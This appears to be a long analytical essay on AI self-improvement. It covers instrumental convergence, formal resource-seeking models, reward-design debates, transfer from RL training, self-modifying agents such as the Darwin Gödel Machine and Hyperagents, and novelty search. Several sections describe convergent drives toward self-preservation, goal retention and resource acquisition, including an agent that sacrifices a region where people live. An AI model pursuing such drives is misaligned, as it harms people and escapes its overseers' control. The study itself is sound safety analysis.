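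The agent can also improve itself more than once. If every 10 days of self-improvement multiplied its speed by 1.5 again, the agent with 100 days should keep improving until it has 30 days left, when another round would only break even. It would then produce 30 × 1.5⁷, or about 513 units. But if the second improvement added only 5 per cent, the agent would need more than 210 days left to make up for the 10 days spent on it, and it has 90. Spending a long time on self-improvement therefore makes sense only if improvements don't become much harder to find.

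### Instrumental convergence

None of these calculations depends on whether the units are chess wins, proofs or paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) develops this sort of observation into the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's examples are preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals, improving one's thinking, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

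He allows for exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and an agent that never bets loses little by having inconsistent probabilities. In an extreme case, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain. At the other extreme, an agent with very ambitious goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would put enormous value on thinking better.

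A goal that looks small can still have a long horizon. Bostrom imagines an agent that maximises expected utility and wants exactly 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99 per cent sure they meet the specification. If each round of checks and repairs halves the remaining doubt, its confidence rises to 99.5 per cent, then 99.75, and so on. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the agent will keep checking, and keep acquiring resources for more checks, as long as this involves no loss of utility and it has nothing better to do. Even a small loss of utility from each check would eventually make it stop.

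According to the thesis, an agent with one goal has a reason to acquire abilities that also help with other goals, but narrow improvements may serve a narrow goal better. Suppose the chess robot could spend 10 days making its general planning 1.5 times as effective or its chess calculations 3 times as fast. If both gains translate directly into wins, it should choose the faster calculations, which won't improve its checkers. General skills are more likely to be the better choice for an agent whose goal involves many kinds of situation, such as one that makes paperclips and has to raise money, negotiate and design machines to do so.

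### A formal model of resource-seeking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of the thesis for resources. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step the agent allocates its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each one. Its resources determine which actions are available, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region:

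U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

If the agent doesn't care about region *i*, then *Uᵢ* is the same whatever happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that the agent still won't leave the region alone if exploiting it yields at least as many resources as it uses, and those resources let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it otherwise could. The same is true of a region the agent does care about, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility.

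They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in region A and doesn't care about region H. Suppose A contains 0, 0, 1 and H contains 1, 0, 1. Using only A, the agent can burn one 0 and flip the other, which leaves two 1s. If it burns two bits in H instead, it can flip both 0s in A and have three 1s there.

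Now suppose the agent cares about H, but only half as much as it cares about A. It burns H's 0, which is worth nothing to it, and then one of H's 1s, because it loses half a point in H and gains a whole point in A. If people lived in H and liked it as it was, the agent's concern for H would not protect them.

The proofs are simple, and their conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. The agent has a single utility function from the start, so we can't use the model to learn whether systems without one would acquire one. The agent always finds the best possible strategy, and extra resources never reduce its options. Only the final state counts, so taking longer is not in itself a disadvantage, whereas time was the deciding factor in the 12-day case above.

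In the model, the agent is also outside the universe it acts on, so self-improvement is awkward to represent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest treating computing power as a resource that lets the agent act more often, but they call this crude. Their theorems are therefore better evidence that a powerful maximiser would seek energy and materials than that it would improve its own thinking.

### An objective that covers many tasks

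The second route puts the variety into the objective. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took this idea as far as it will go in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines an agent's intelligence as its average success across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent's policy.
- μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. It might be a game of chess, a maze or a stock market. Total reward in each environment can't exceed 1.
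- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments have low values.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it.

The weights determine every trade-off between tasks. For example, suppose there are only two environments, a maze that takes 3 bits to describe and a market that takes 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent X earns 0.6 in the maze and 0.5 in the market, and agent Y earns 0.5 and 0.8.

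Υ(X) = 0.6/8 + 0.5/32 = 0.0906

Υ(Y) = 0.5/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.0875

Neither agent dominates the other, but the measure ranks X higher because it gives a point in the maze four times the weight of a point in the market.

This ranking depends on the language in which the programs are written. If the language described the market in 3 bits and the maze in 5, Y would win by 0.116 to 0.081. Legg and Hutter's objective is single, and it becomes fixed and identifiable once somebody chooses a language, but that choice partly determines how much each environment counts, as choosing weights would. Nobody can use the exact measure as an acceptance test, because no program can calculate *K* for every environment.

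The measure is also an objective for whoever is comparing agents, but the agents need not share it. An agent can score well by learning what each environment rewards, without trying to maximize its average across all of them.

### Whether one reward is enough

Legg and Hutter get breadth by averaging over many environments. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that a single reward in one sufficiently rich environment could produce breadth too. Its hypothesis is that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise reward.

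"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel rewarded for avoiding hunger. The squirrel needs perception to recognise good nuts, movement to collect them, memory to find them again, and social skills to stop other squirrels stealing them. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It might benefit from understanding conversation, because people's plans for dinner help to predict the next mess. On this view, an agent that learns well enough will acquire whatever abilities raise its reward, so designers don't need a separate objective for each ability.

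The game-playing program AlphaZero is the best evidence that pursuing one objective can produce gains on many tasks. It was rewarded only for the results of games, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames. It didn't learn to talk, because nothing in a board game requires that. So a reward produces only the abilities that are useful for earning it in the agent's environment. Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee of how much experience an agent would need to learn those abilities.

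Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that some problems call for several rewards, kept separate. They point out that animals have distinct drives such as hunger and thirst, and that a weighted sum of aims can never select some of the compromises people want. Suppose a coding agent can follow one of three policies, which score as follows on speed and security:

| Policy | Speed | Security |
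|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Secure | 0 | 10 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |

A customer may well want the balanced policy, but no weighted sum will rank it first. It scores 4 under any weights that add up to 1, while the better of the other two policies always scores at least 5.

This argument counts against weighted sums, but not against all single-number rewards. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, the balanced policy would win 4 to 0. But someone has to choose that rule before training begins, and a single number also discards information. A reward of 4 could mean that the agent was slow, insecure or both, so the agent can't tell what to fix. If the customer later cares more about speed, an agent that kept separate records of speed and security can choose again from what it already knows, whereas one trained on a single number may have to relearn.

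Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety, because an agent that maximises one number has no incentive to protect anything the number leaves out. Silver and colleagues could answer that the reward should include whatever is missing. The disagreement is partly about whether designers can specify in advance everything they care about and how to trade those things off. Even if they can't, an agent that learns from several rewards still needs some way to choose when the rewards conflict, although the rule could change from one occasion to the next.

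### Evidence from training on mathematics and code

Researchers can measure how far one narrow reward improves a language model's other abilities by training the model on one kind of problem and testing it on others. Mathematics and programming suit these experiments because a program can check the answers, either against a known solution or by running tests, and turn the result into a reward. The experiments are only a weak test of Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, since solving a set of maths problems is far less demanding than a squirrel's life in a forest.

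In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the open model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, and it also improved at coding, science questions and planning. A second copy learned from the same problems by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions. It also became much better at mathematics, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2 to 42.3, so the effect on other tasks depended on the training method as well as the subject.

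Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with reinforcement learning on maths problems from the same collection. Their results were more mixed. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

| Task | Qwen, in Huan and colleagues | Qwen, in Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma, in Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
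|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | Not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

The two trained versions of Qwen have nearly the same planning score, but the untrained model's score differs by more than 40 points between the papers. Much of the 55-point gain in the first column may therefore come from how the researchers tested the untrained model, for instance if it often failed to give its answer in the expected form. The last two columns compare the models more fairly. Training on the same maths problems made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma.

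*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of existing models, found a more negative average effect. It compared 18 open models with the versions their developers had trained them from. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the areas covered by the training and fell by an average of 3.19 points outside them. Results outside the training areas ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Training on mathematics tended to help with code, and vice versa, but training on these subjects didn't help with law, finance or medicine.

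Even the results for code differ between studies. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 maths problems, and its score on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, rose from 58.5 to 82.9. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found almost no change on HumanEval at any model size, and its largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that maths training helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance.

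The difficulty of the problems may explain some of this. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on either a full range of maths problems or mainly hard ones. The model trained mainly on hard problems scored higher on a maths competition (21.7 versus 15.8) but lower on the coding benchmark HumanEval (73.1 versus 82.3). An acceptance test that measured only mathematics would have selected the model trained mainly on hard problems.

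### What transfers, and why

Some abilities seem much easier to improve indirectly than others. In *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Base gained 24.2 points on a maths test after training on logic puzzles, almost as much as the 25.7 points it gained from training on mathematics. Maths training helped with logic much less, raising the model's logic score from 21.3 to 30.3, while logic training raised it to 97.7. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern across six subjects. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other subjects, but logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output needed direct training.

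Both groups suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in its original training data, so almost any reasoning practice brought out the ability. If so, some of the apparent transfer is better use of what the model had already learned. When Yin and colleagues sorted their models' mistakes on a maths test, reasoning errors had fallen from 26.6 to about 20 per cent of all answers. Tidier formatting can't explain all of the improvement, because only 1.8 per cent of all answers had been correctly reasoned but badly formatted to begin with.

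Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why the same training can help with one task and hurt another. In their model, a language model first selects a strategy and then carries it out. Training on one subject makes the strategies that work there more common, and this preference carries over to problems that look similar. If training continues long enough, only the favoured strategies remain, in the same proportions relative to one another as before training.

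Suppose that on some new kind of problem the untrained model uses algebra 20 per cent of the time, searches through cases 30 per cent of the time and draws a diagram 50 per cent of the time. Training has favoured the first two. Algebra's share then becomes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 40 per cent

Assuming that the model carries out the strategy correctly, its success rate on the new problem doubles from 50 to 100 per cent if only algebra solves it, and falls to zero if only a diagram does.

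The real model's behaviour partly fits this account. On 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each, maths training reduced the average number of different strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. These may have been new strategies, or rare ones that would have appeared in a larger sample.

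Both effects appear when models get many attempts at each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, training raised the chance of solving a problem on the first attempt from 15.7 to 33.5 per cent. But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 83 per cent, while the untrained model solved 90 per cent. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, where the untrained model rarely succeeded, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

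### Rewarding breadth directly

If transfer from a narrow reward is unreliable, developers can reward a wider range of behaviour. Yin and colleagues trained another copy of their 4B model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests. A reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the replies without correct answers to compare them with.

| Test | Before training | Trained on maths answers | Trained on chat with a reward model |
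|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The broader reward produced almost all the gains of the narrow one in mathematics and short programs, and much larger gains in conversation. Another language model scored the conversations. A second judge gave much lower scores, 21.9 for the chat-trained model and 8.9 for the maths-trained one, but ranked the two models in the same order.

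Developers can also combine checkable tasks, and then it matters whether they do so all at once or in turn. Yang and colleagues trained their model on mathematics, science and logic in different arrangements:

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
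| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |

Training on a mixture of the subjects amounts to using one fixed objective that averages over them, while training on them one at a time changes the objective at each stage. The fixed mixture had the best average in this small model, although one of the sequences did better on mathematics. The order in which the model practised the three subjects changed the average by 13 points.

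## Improvement with many tests, archives or novelty instead of one objective

In most of these experiments, developers chose one reward and trained one model on it. Other systems improve by rewriting software without changing the model's weights. Some keep many versions at once, use several scores, or reward a version for being different, so they are a harder test of the claim that self-improvement needs a single objective.

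### An improver applied to its own code

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes another program and a utility function that scores it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, the researchers could run it on its own code.

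To do this they needed a score for improvers. They used the average result that an improver achieves on a set of training tasks:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks

Here *u* is a task's own utility function, *s* is a first attempt at solving it, and *L* is the language model. An improver that turns three poor solutions into ones scoring 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 has a û of 0.6. In each round, the current improver tries to write an improver with a higher û, and the new improver replaces it.

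The main task was to find a hidden rule from examples. Each example was a ten-bit string labelled by whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions was odd or even, and a few labels were wrong. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new examples rose over one to three rounds. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell, and only 12 per cent of the GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3 per cent. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. All three models had the same objective, so a clearly stated objective was not enough to produce improvement.

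One of GPT-4's improvers also beat the original on five tasks not used in its development. The score rose from 21.2 to 75.1 per cent on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, but only from 20.6 to 22.1 per cent on an assignment problem.

STOP's objective is single, fixed and identifiable, and precision seems to have helped. When the researchers described the utility function in English instead of showing its source code, the model made fewer substantial improvements. But the objective measures how well an improver works on other programs, and a higher score may not mean it is better at improving itself. The rule for using the scores is part of the improver, so it changes too. GPT-4 wrote some versions that kept several good solutions instead of one, and others that sometimes moved to a worse solution to explore.

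### Several scores and many programs

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad round can damage every later one. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, keeps a database of programs instead. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

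1. It picks a parent program from the database, along with some other past programs for inspiration.
2. It shows them to a language model, which proposes an edit to the parent.
3. It runs the evaluation function on the result.
4. It stores promising programs in the database with their scores.

The database draws on MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by some feature, such as length, and keeps the best program in each cell. It can then keep both a 20-line program that scores 60 and a 200-line program that scores 80, because programs in different cells are never compared. Like dominance, this rule leaves many pairs unranked, but the search is less likely to stall because a new program only has to outscore the one in its cell.

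AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method of the previous 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent.

Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results on the one measure they cared about. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work in different ways, which gives the language model more varied ideas to build on. For example, a user who cares only about speed might also score memory use. The database would then keep a slower program that stores data compactly, and the language model might later use that idea to write the fastest program.

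Even with one fixed target, the ranking of programs can change as the search goes on. For many of the mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved search programs, each of which had a limited time to improve the best construction found so far. Suppose program P can raise a construction's score from 10 to 50 but cannot improve one that already scores 90, while program Q can raise a score from 10 to 15 or from 90 to 92. P would then rank above Q early in the search but below it near the end. Novikov and colleagues report that early programs made large gains from poor starting points, while later ones made fine adjustments.

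### An archive of agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to an agent's own code, using tests instead of the proof that the original Gödel machine needs before it changes itself. The system starts with one simple coding agent, whose language model stays fixed. In each round, a parent agent edits a copy of its own code, and the system tests the copy on a coding benchmark. If the copy still works and can still edit code, the system adds it to an archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

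The score instead affects which agents become parents. Each agent's chance is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can edit code. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of the tasks and has nine such children, while agent B solves 30 per cent and has none. A's weight is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and B's is 0.119 × 1 = 0.119. If they were the only two agents, the system would pick B about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it favours agents that have had few chances to reproduce, whether or not they behave in new ways.

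After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20 per cent. On part of another benchmark, Polyglot, the share rose from 14 to 38 per cent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
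| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row always builds on its latest working agent, even when that agent has got worse, so scores no longer affect which agent becomes the parent. Its result therefore doesn't show that an archive is essential. The version that always picks the highest scorer is a fairer comparison, because it behaves much like an ordinary loop that keeps only improvements. The full system beat it by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, where 8 points is four tasks out of 50.

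The history of the best SWE-bench agent helps explain the advantage. Two of its ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. An acceptance test that required a higher score every time would have discarded both.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a single, fixed objective but doesn't require each change to advance it. The gains also carried over to other settings. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 14.2 per cent for the starting agent.

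An agent's own score may not be the best guide to its value as a parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, that guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. An agent that scores 45 could then be a better parent than one that scores 50, if the first agent's descendants reach 60 and the second's never pass 51.

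### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers wrote the step that turns test results into suggestions for improvement, and the agent can't edit that step. This limit matters less for coding than for a task like writing poetry, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the agent that does the tasks and the agent that makes the edits into one program, and the system can rewrite all of it. Besides coding, they tried it on predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and on writing a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median score over five runs on test tasks that the system did not use while improving itself.

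| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed editing procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The difference between Hyperagents and the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, but Hyperagents didn't require the work of adapting it by hand.

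In the robot experiment, the agent also did well on a goal it had not practised. During self-improvement, it wrote rewards for walking forward, but it was tested on writing rewards that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. Its rewards usually made the robot jump, while those from the hand-adapted system often only made it stand tall.

To test whether the editing procedure had improved, the researchers moved it to a new task, marking solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. Over 50 rounds, the original procedure produced a median gain of zero, while the evolved procedure produced 0.620 when it started from the original task agent. Moving the evolved task agent without the procedure gave only 0.100. This is good evidence of recursive self-improvement, since the system had become better at making improvements. There is less evidence that such gains build on one another. When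 the whole system kept rewriting itself for 200 rounds, it reached a final score of 0.640 with a head start from the earlier tasks and 0.610 without one, a difference that was not significant.

The objective stayed fixed throughout. Hyperagents could not change the tasks or how the researchers scored them, and in the main experiments it could not change how the system picked parents. But the agent did change the aims it wrote down for itself. In one run, it noted that version 55 was its most accurate paper reviewer, at 63 per cent, but was "too harsh" because it accepted only a quarter of the papers. It rated version 64 as better balanced, with an accuracy of 61 per cent. After version 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers and its accuracy fell to 52 per cent, the agent set itself a target of rejecting between 55 and 65 per cent. An agent can thus revise its working aims from round to round while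 a fixed external test measures the results.

### Better software or more attempts

A higher score doesn't always mean that a system has improved. A language model's harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it) can raise the score just by making the model work longer on each task. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes did this. One had the agent attempt a task several times and used a model to pick the best attempt. The Darwin Gödel Machine's better agents also cost more to run.

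*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic redesign of the harness with using a similar amount of computation on the tasks themselves. The comparison used 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, three models and a budget of five attempts per task. The figures are averages across the models. In the last column, a task counts as solved if any attempt passed its tests.

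| Method | Tests hidden | Tests available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Redesigning one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Redesigning a harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In both columns, the best method did not change the harness. A redesigned harness might still be worth having if it worked on new tasks, because developers would need to redesign it only once. Wang and colleagues checked this by redesigning the harness on 45 tasks, using 10 more to choose the best version, and testing it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after the redesign.

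This result may not hold for other tasks or longer runs. Wang and colleagues point out that a simple harness already suits Terminal-Bench, so there may have been little to gain from redesigning it. Their loop also ran for only five rounds, compared with 80 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, redesigning the harness for each game raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same budget of moves. The agents wrote themselves useful tools, such as one for spotting changes between two frames.

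Other work reports gains on Terminal-Bench. In *DarwinX* (2026), an evolved harness solved 83.2 per cent of the tasks, while the same model in a standard harness solved 78.0 per cent at a higher effort setting. The evolved harness used most of its extra computation on the six tasks that it newly solved. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) also compares instructions evolved separately for each task with the same model at higher effort. But raising the effort setting is different from allowing five full attempts, so these results don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues. To show that a loop improved an agent, researchers need to test the agent on new tasks and give the old version equal computation.

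### Searching for novelty

All the systems so far use a score for performance somewhere. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley asked what would happen without one. Their method, novelty search, rewards a program only for behaving differently from earlier programs:

1. Choose a way to describe behaviour, such as where a robot ends up in a maze.
2. Run each new program and compare its behaviour with an archive of past behaviours.
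3. Score its novelty as the average distance to its nearest neighbours in the archive.
4. Use the most novel programs as parents, and add new behaviours to the archive.
5. Stop if a program happens to solve the problem.

Suppose each robot starts at (0, 0) and the exit is 10 metres north, at (0, 10). A corridor leads north but ends at a wall at (0, 8). The route that reaches the exit begins by going 6 metres east. The archive holds robots that stopped at (0, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 8). Two new robots stop at (0, 7) and (6, 0).

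| Where the robot stops | Distance to exit | Average distance to two nearest past behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 7) | 3 | (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 |
| (6, 0) | 11.7 | (6 + 7.2) / 2 = 6.6 |

A search that rewards closeness to the exit scores the robot in the dead end higher than the robot that went east, which is further from the exit than when it started. In novelty search, stopping in the corridor scores lower and lower as the archive fills up with robots that stopped there, so the search moves east and eventually round the wall. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments with a maze of this kind, novelty search nearly always found the exit, while the search that rewarded closeness usually got stuck.

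Novelty search can help because the steps towards a solution may not look like the solution. It keeps these steps without needing a test for whether they lead to one. The two weaker ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent were similar intermediate steps.

Novelty search works less well when there are too many ways to be different. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall of a maze, robots could keep finding new places to stop outside it, and novelty search rarely reached the exit. The same could happen with coding agents. If we describe an agent by which of 100 tasks it solves, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. Novelty search could keep finding agents that each solve a different handful of easy tasks, without ever finding one that solves more. It also gives little reward for refining a good solution, because a slightly better version behaves in almost the same way.

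Describing agents by how many tasks they solve would avoid the endless variety, because there are then only 101 possible behaviours. But it would also bring back the objective, since once the archive has plenty of weak agents, the main way to be new is to solve more tasks. MAP-Elites is a compromise that searches for variety between cells and quality within each one.

Open-ended search goes further by looking for new kinds of things without a fixed goal. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce evolution's endless novelty in computers. An open-ended system may invent problems as well as solutions, so that each solution leads to a harder problem. Most new things are uninteresting, so some researchers ask a language model to judge what people would find interesting. Nobody can fully state that standard, and it may change with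 what the model has already seen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues define open-endedness as having no fixed objective, and acknowledge that a fixed set of tasks limits their own system.

### Natural selection and AI services

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and brains, although no agent was trying to make them. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Those variants become more common without anything having to compare them or foresee the result. If 1 per cent of a population has an inherited trait that leads to 10 per cent more offspring, over 99 per cent will have it after 100 generations.

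Which traits succeed depends on an organism's surroundings, including other organisms. White fur hides an animal in snow but exposes it in a forest. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types, and each does well when a particular one of the others is common. The most successful type therefore keeps changing, in a cycle like the one that versions X, Y and Z formed under majority voting. Evolution can greatly improve particular abilities without making organisms better by any single standard.

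The engineer Eric Drexler described a similar possibility for AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that improving AI is a collection of research and engineering tasks that many separate AI services could do. One might design chips, another speed up training code, and a third select data. Each would make the others more productive, so the technology as a whole could improve recursively without any system having that as its goal. If the three services made training 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1 times as efficient, together they would make it about 1.52 times as efficient.

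AlphaEvolve's work at Google is a small example of self-improvement without a single objective. Engineers used it to schedule jobs in data centres, simplify a circuit in AI chips and speed up calculations used in training, with a separate evaluation function for each problem. One result was faster training for the language model that AlphaEvolve runs on, so the system contributed to its own development even though each run optimised only its own part.

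Separate scores can also conflict. A chip service might save power by making calculations less precise, which could make the training service need twice as many steps. Somebody has to measure the combined result and decide which change to undo. The services may not be separate either. At Anthropic, Claude both writes code and reviews it. If one model supplied every service and had a goal of its own, dividing the work into small tasks would not remove that goal.

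### Whether each process hides an objective

A defender of the single-objective view can reply that all these processes do have an objective, whether a benchmark, reproductive success or a developer's judgement. The table compares them.

| Process | What changes | What is scored | What is kept | Single? | Fixed? | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Improver's code | Average result on training tasks | Latest improver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
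| AlphaEvolve | User's program | One or more measures | A varied set of good programs | Sometimes | During a run | Mostly |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's code | Benchmark performance | Every agent that can still edit code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperagents | Agent's code and editing procedure | Performance on one or more kinds of task | An archive of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Novelty search | Programs | Difference from past behaviour | New behaviours | Yes | No | Yes |
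| Natural selection | Inherited traits | Nothing | Traits of whatever reproduces | No | No | No |
| AI services | Many tools and models | Each service's own measure | Whatever developers adopt | No | No | Partly |

The reply is largely right about the four software systems. In each of them, people supply the standard from outside. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls AlphaEvolve's evaluator a "fitness function" and notes that it usually comes from the user. These systems therefore don't show that software can improve without an objective. They do show that an objective can guide a search without having to approve every step, and that several measures can work better than one. (A fixed test is also no guarantee of real progress, since acceptance scores can rise while correctness outside the test falls, as Pu and colleagues note.)

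The reply is weaker for novelty search. "Be different from everything in the archive" is a single rule, but the same robot, stopping at the same place, could score high in round 1 and almost nothing in round 50. The objective therefore fails the earlier test for being fixed, which asks whether the same change with the same effects would get the same verdict. It also differs from the researchers' goal, which is a robot that reaches the exit. They use that goal only to recognise a solution once the search has found one. So a process can produce results that count as improvements by a standard that doesn't guide it.

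For natural selection, the reply is almost uninformative. If "reproductive success" just means leaving descendants, then evolution favours it by definition, whichever traits spread. The claim resembles the utility function that Everitt and colleagues constructed to fit any behaviour. Biologists can make it informative by measuring which traits help in a particular place, but those measurements may not hold elsewhere. They describe what selection is doing in that place, and nothing in the process has to represent them.

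A developer's judgement is more like a real objective, because developers want something and reject results that don't provide it. But what they want may change and may be hard to state. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working with AlphaEvolve to find the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They discovered part of what they needed to ask for by seeing what it produced. The evaluation function was fixed within each run but changed over the course of the project.

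### Carrying out improvements and wanting them

Even when a process has an objective, the system that makes the improvements need not have the same one. It can be good at making improvements without choosing its actions for the sake of improvement.

Suppose system S0 solves programming tasks, S1 builds systems like S0, and S2 builds systems like S1. Telling S2 to get programming tasks solved and leaving it to work out the rest assumes that S2 will pursue any goal we give it. But training on a goal instills habits that served the goal in training, which is not the same as instilling the goal. For example, S2 might have learned to give every S1 a step that tries several designs, because this helped when tests were cheap. It might keep adding that step when tests are expensive. Similarly, our taste for sugar helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and we still have it when sugar harms us.

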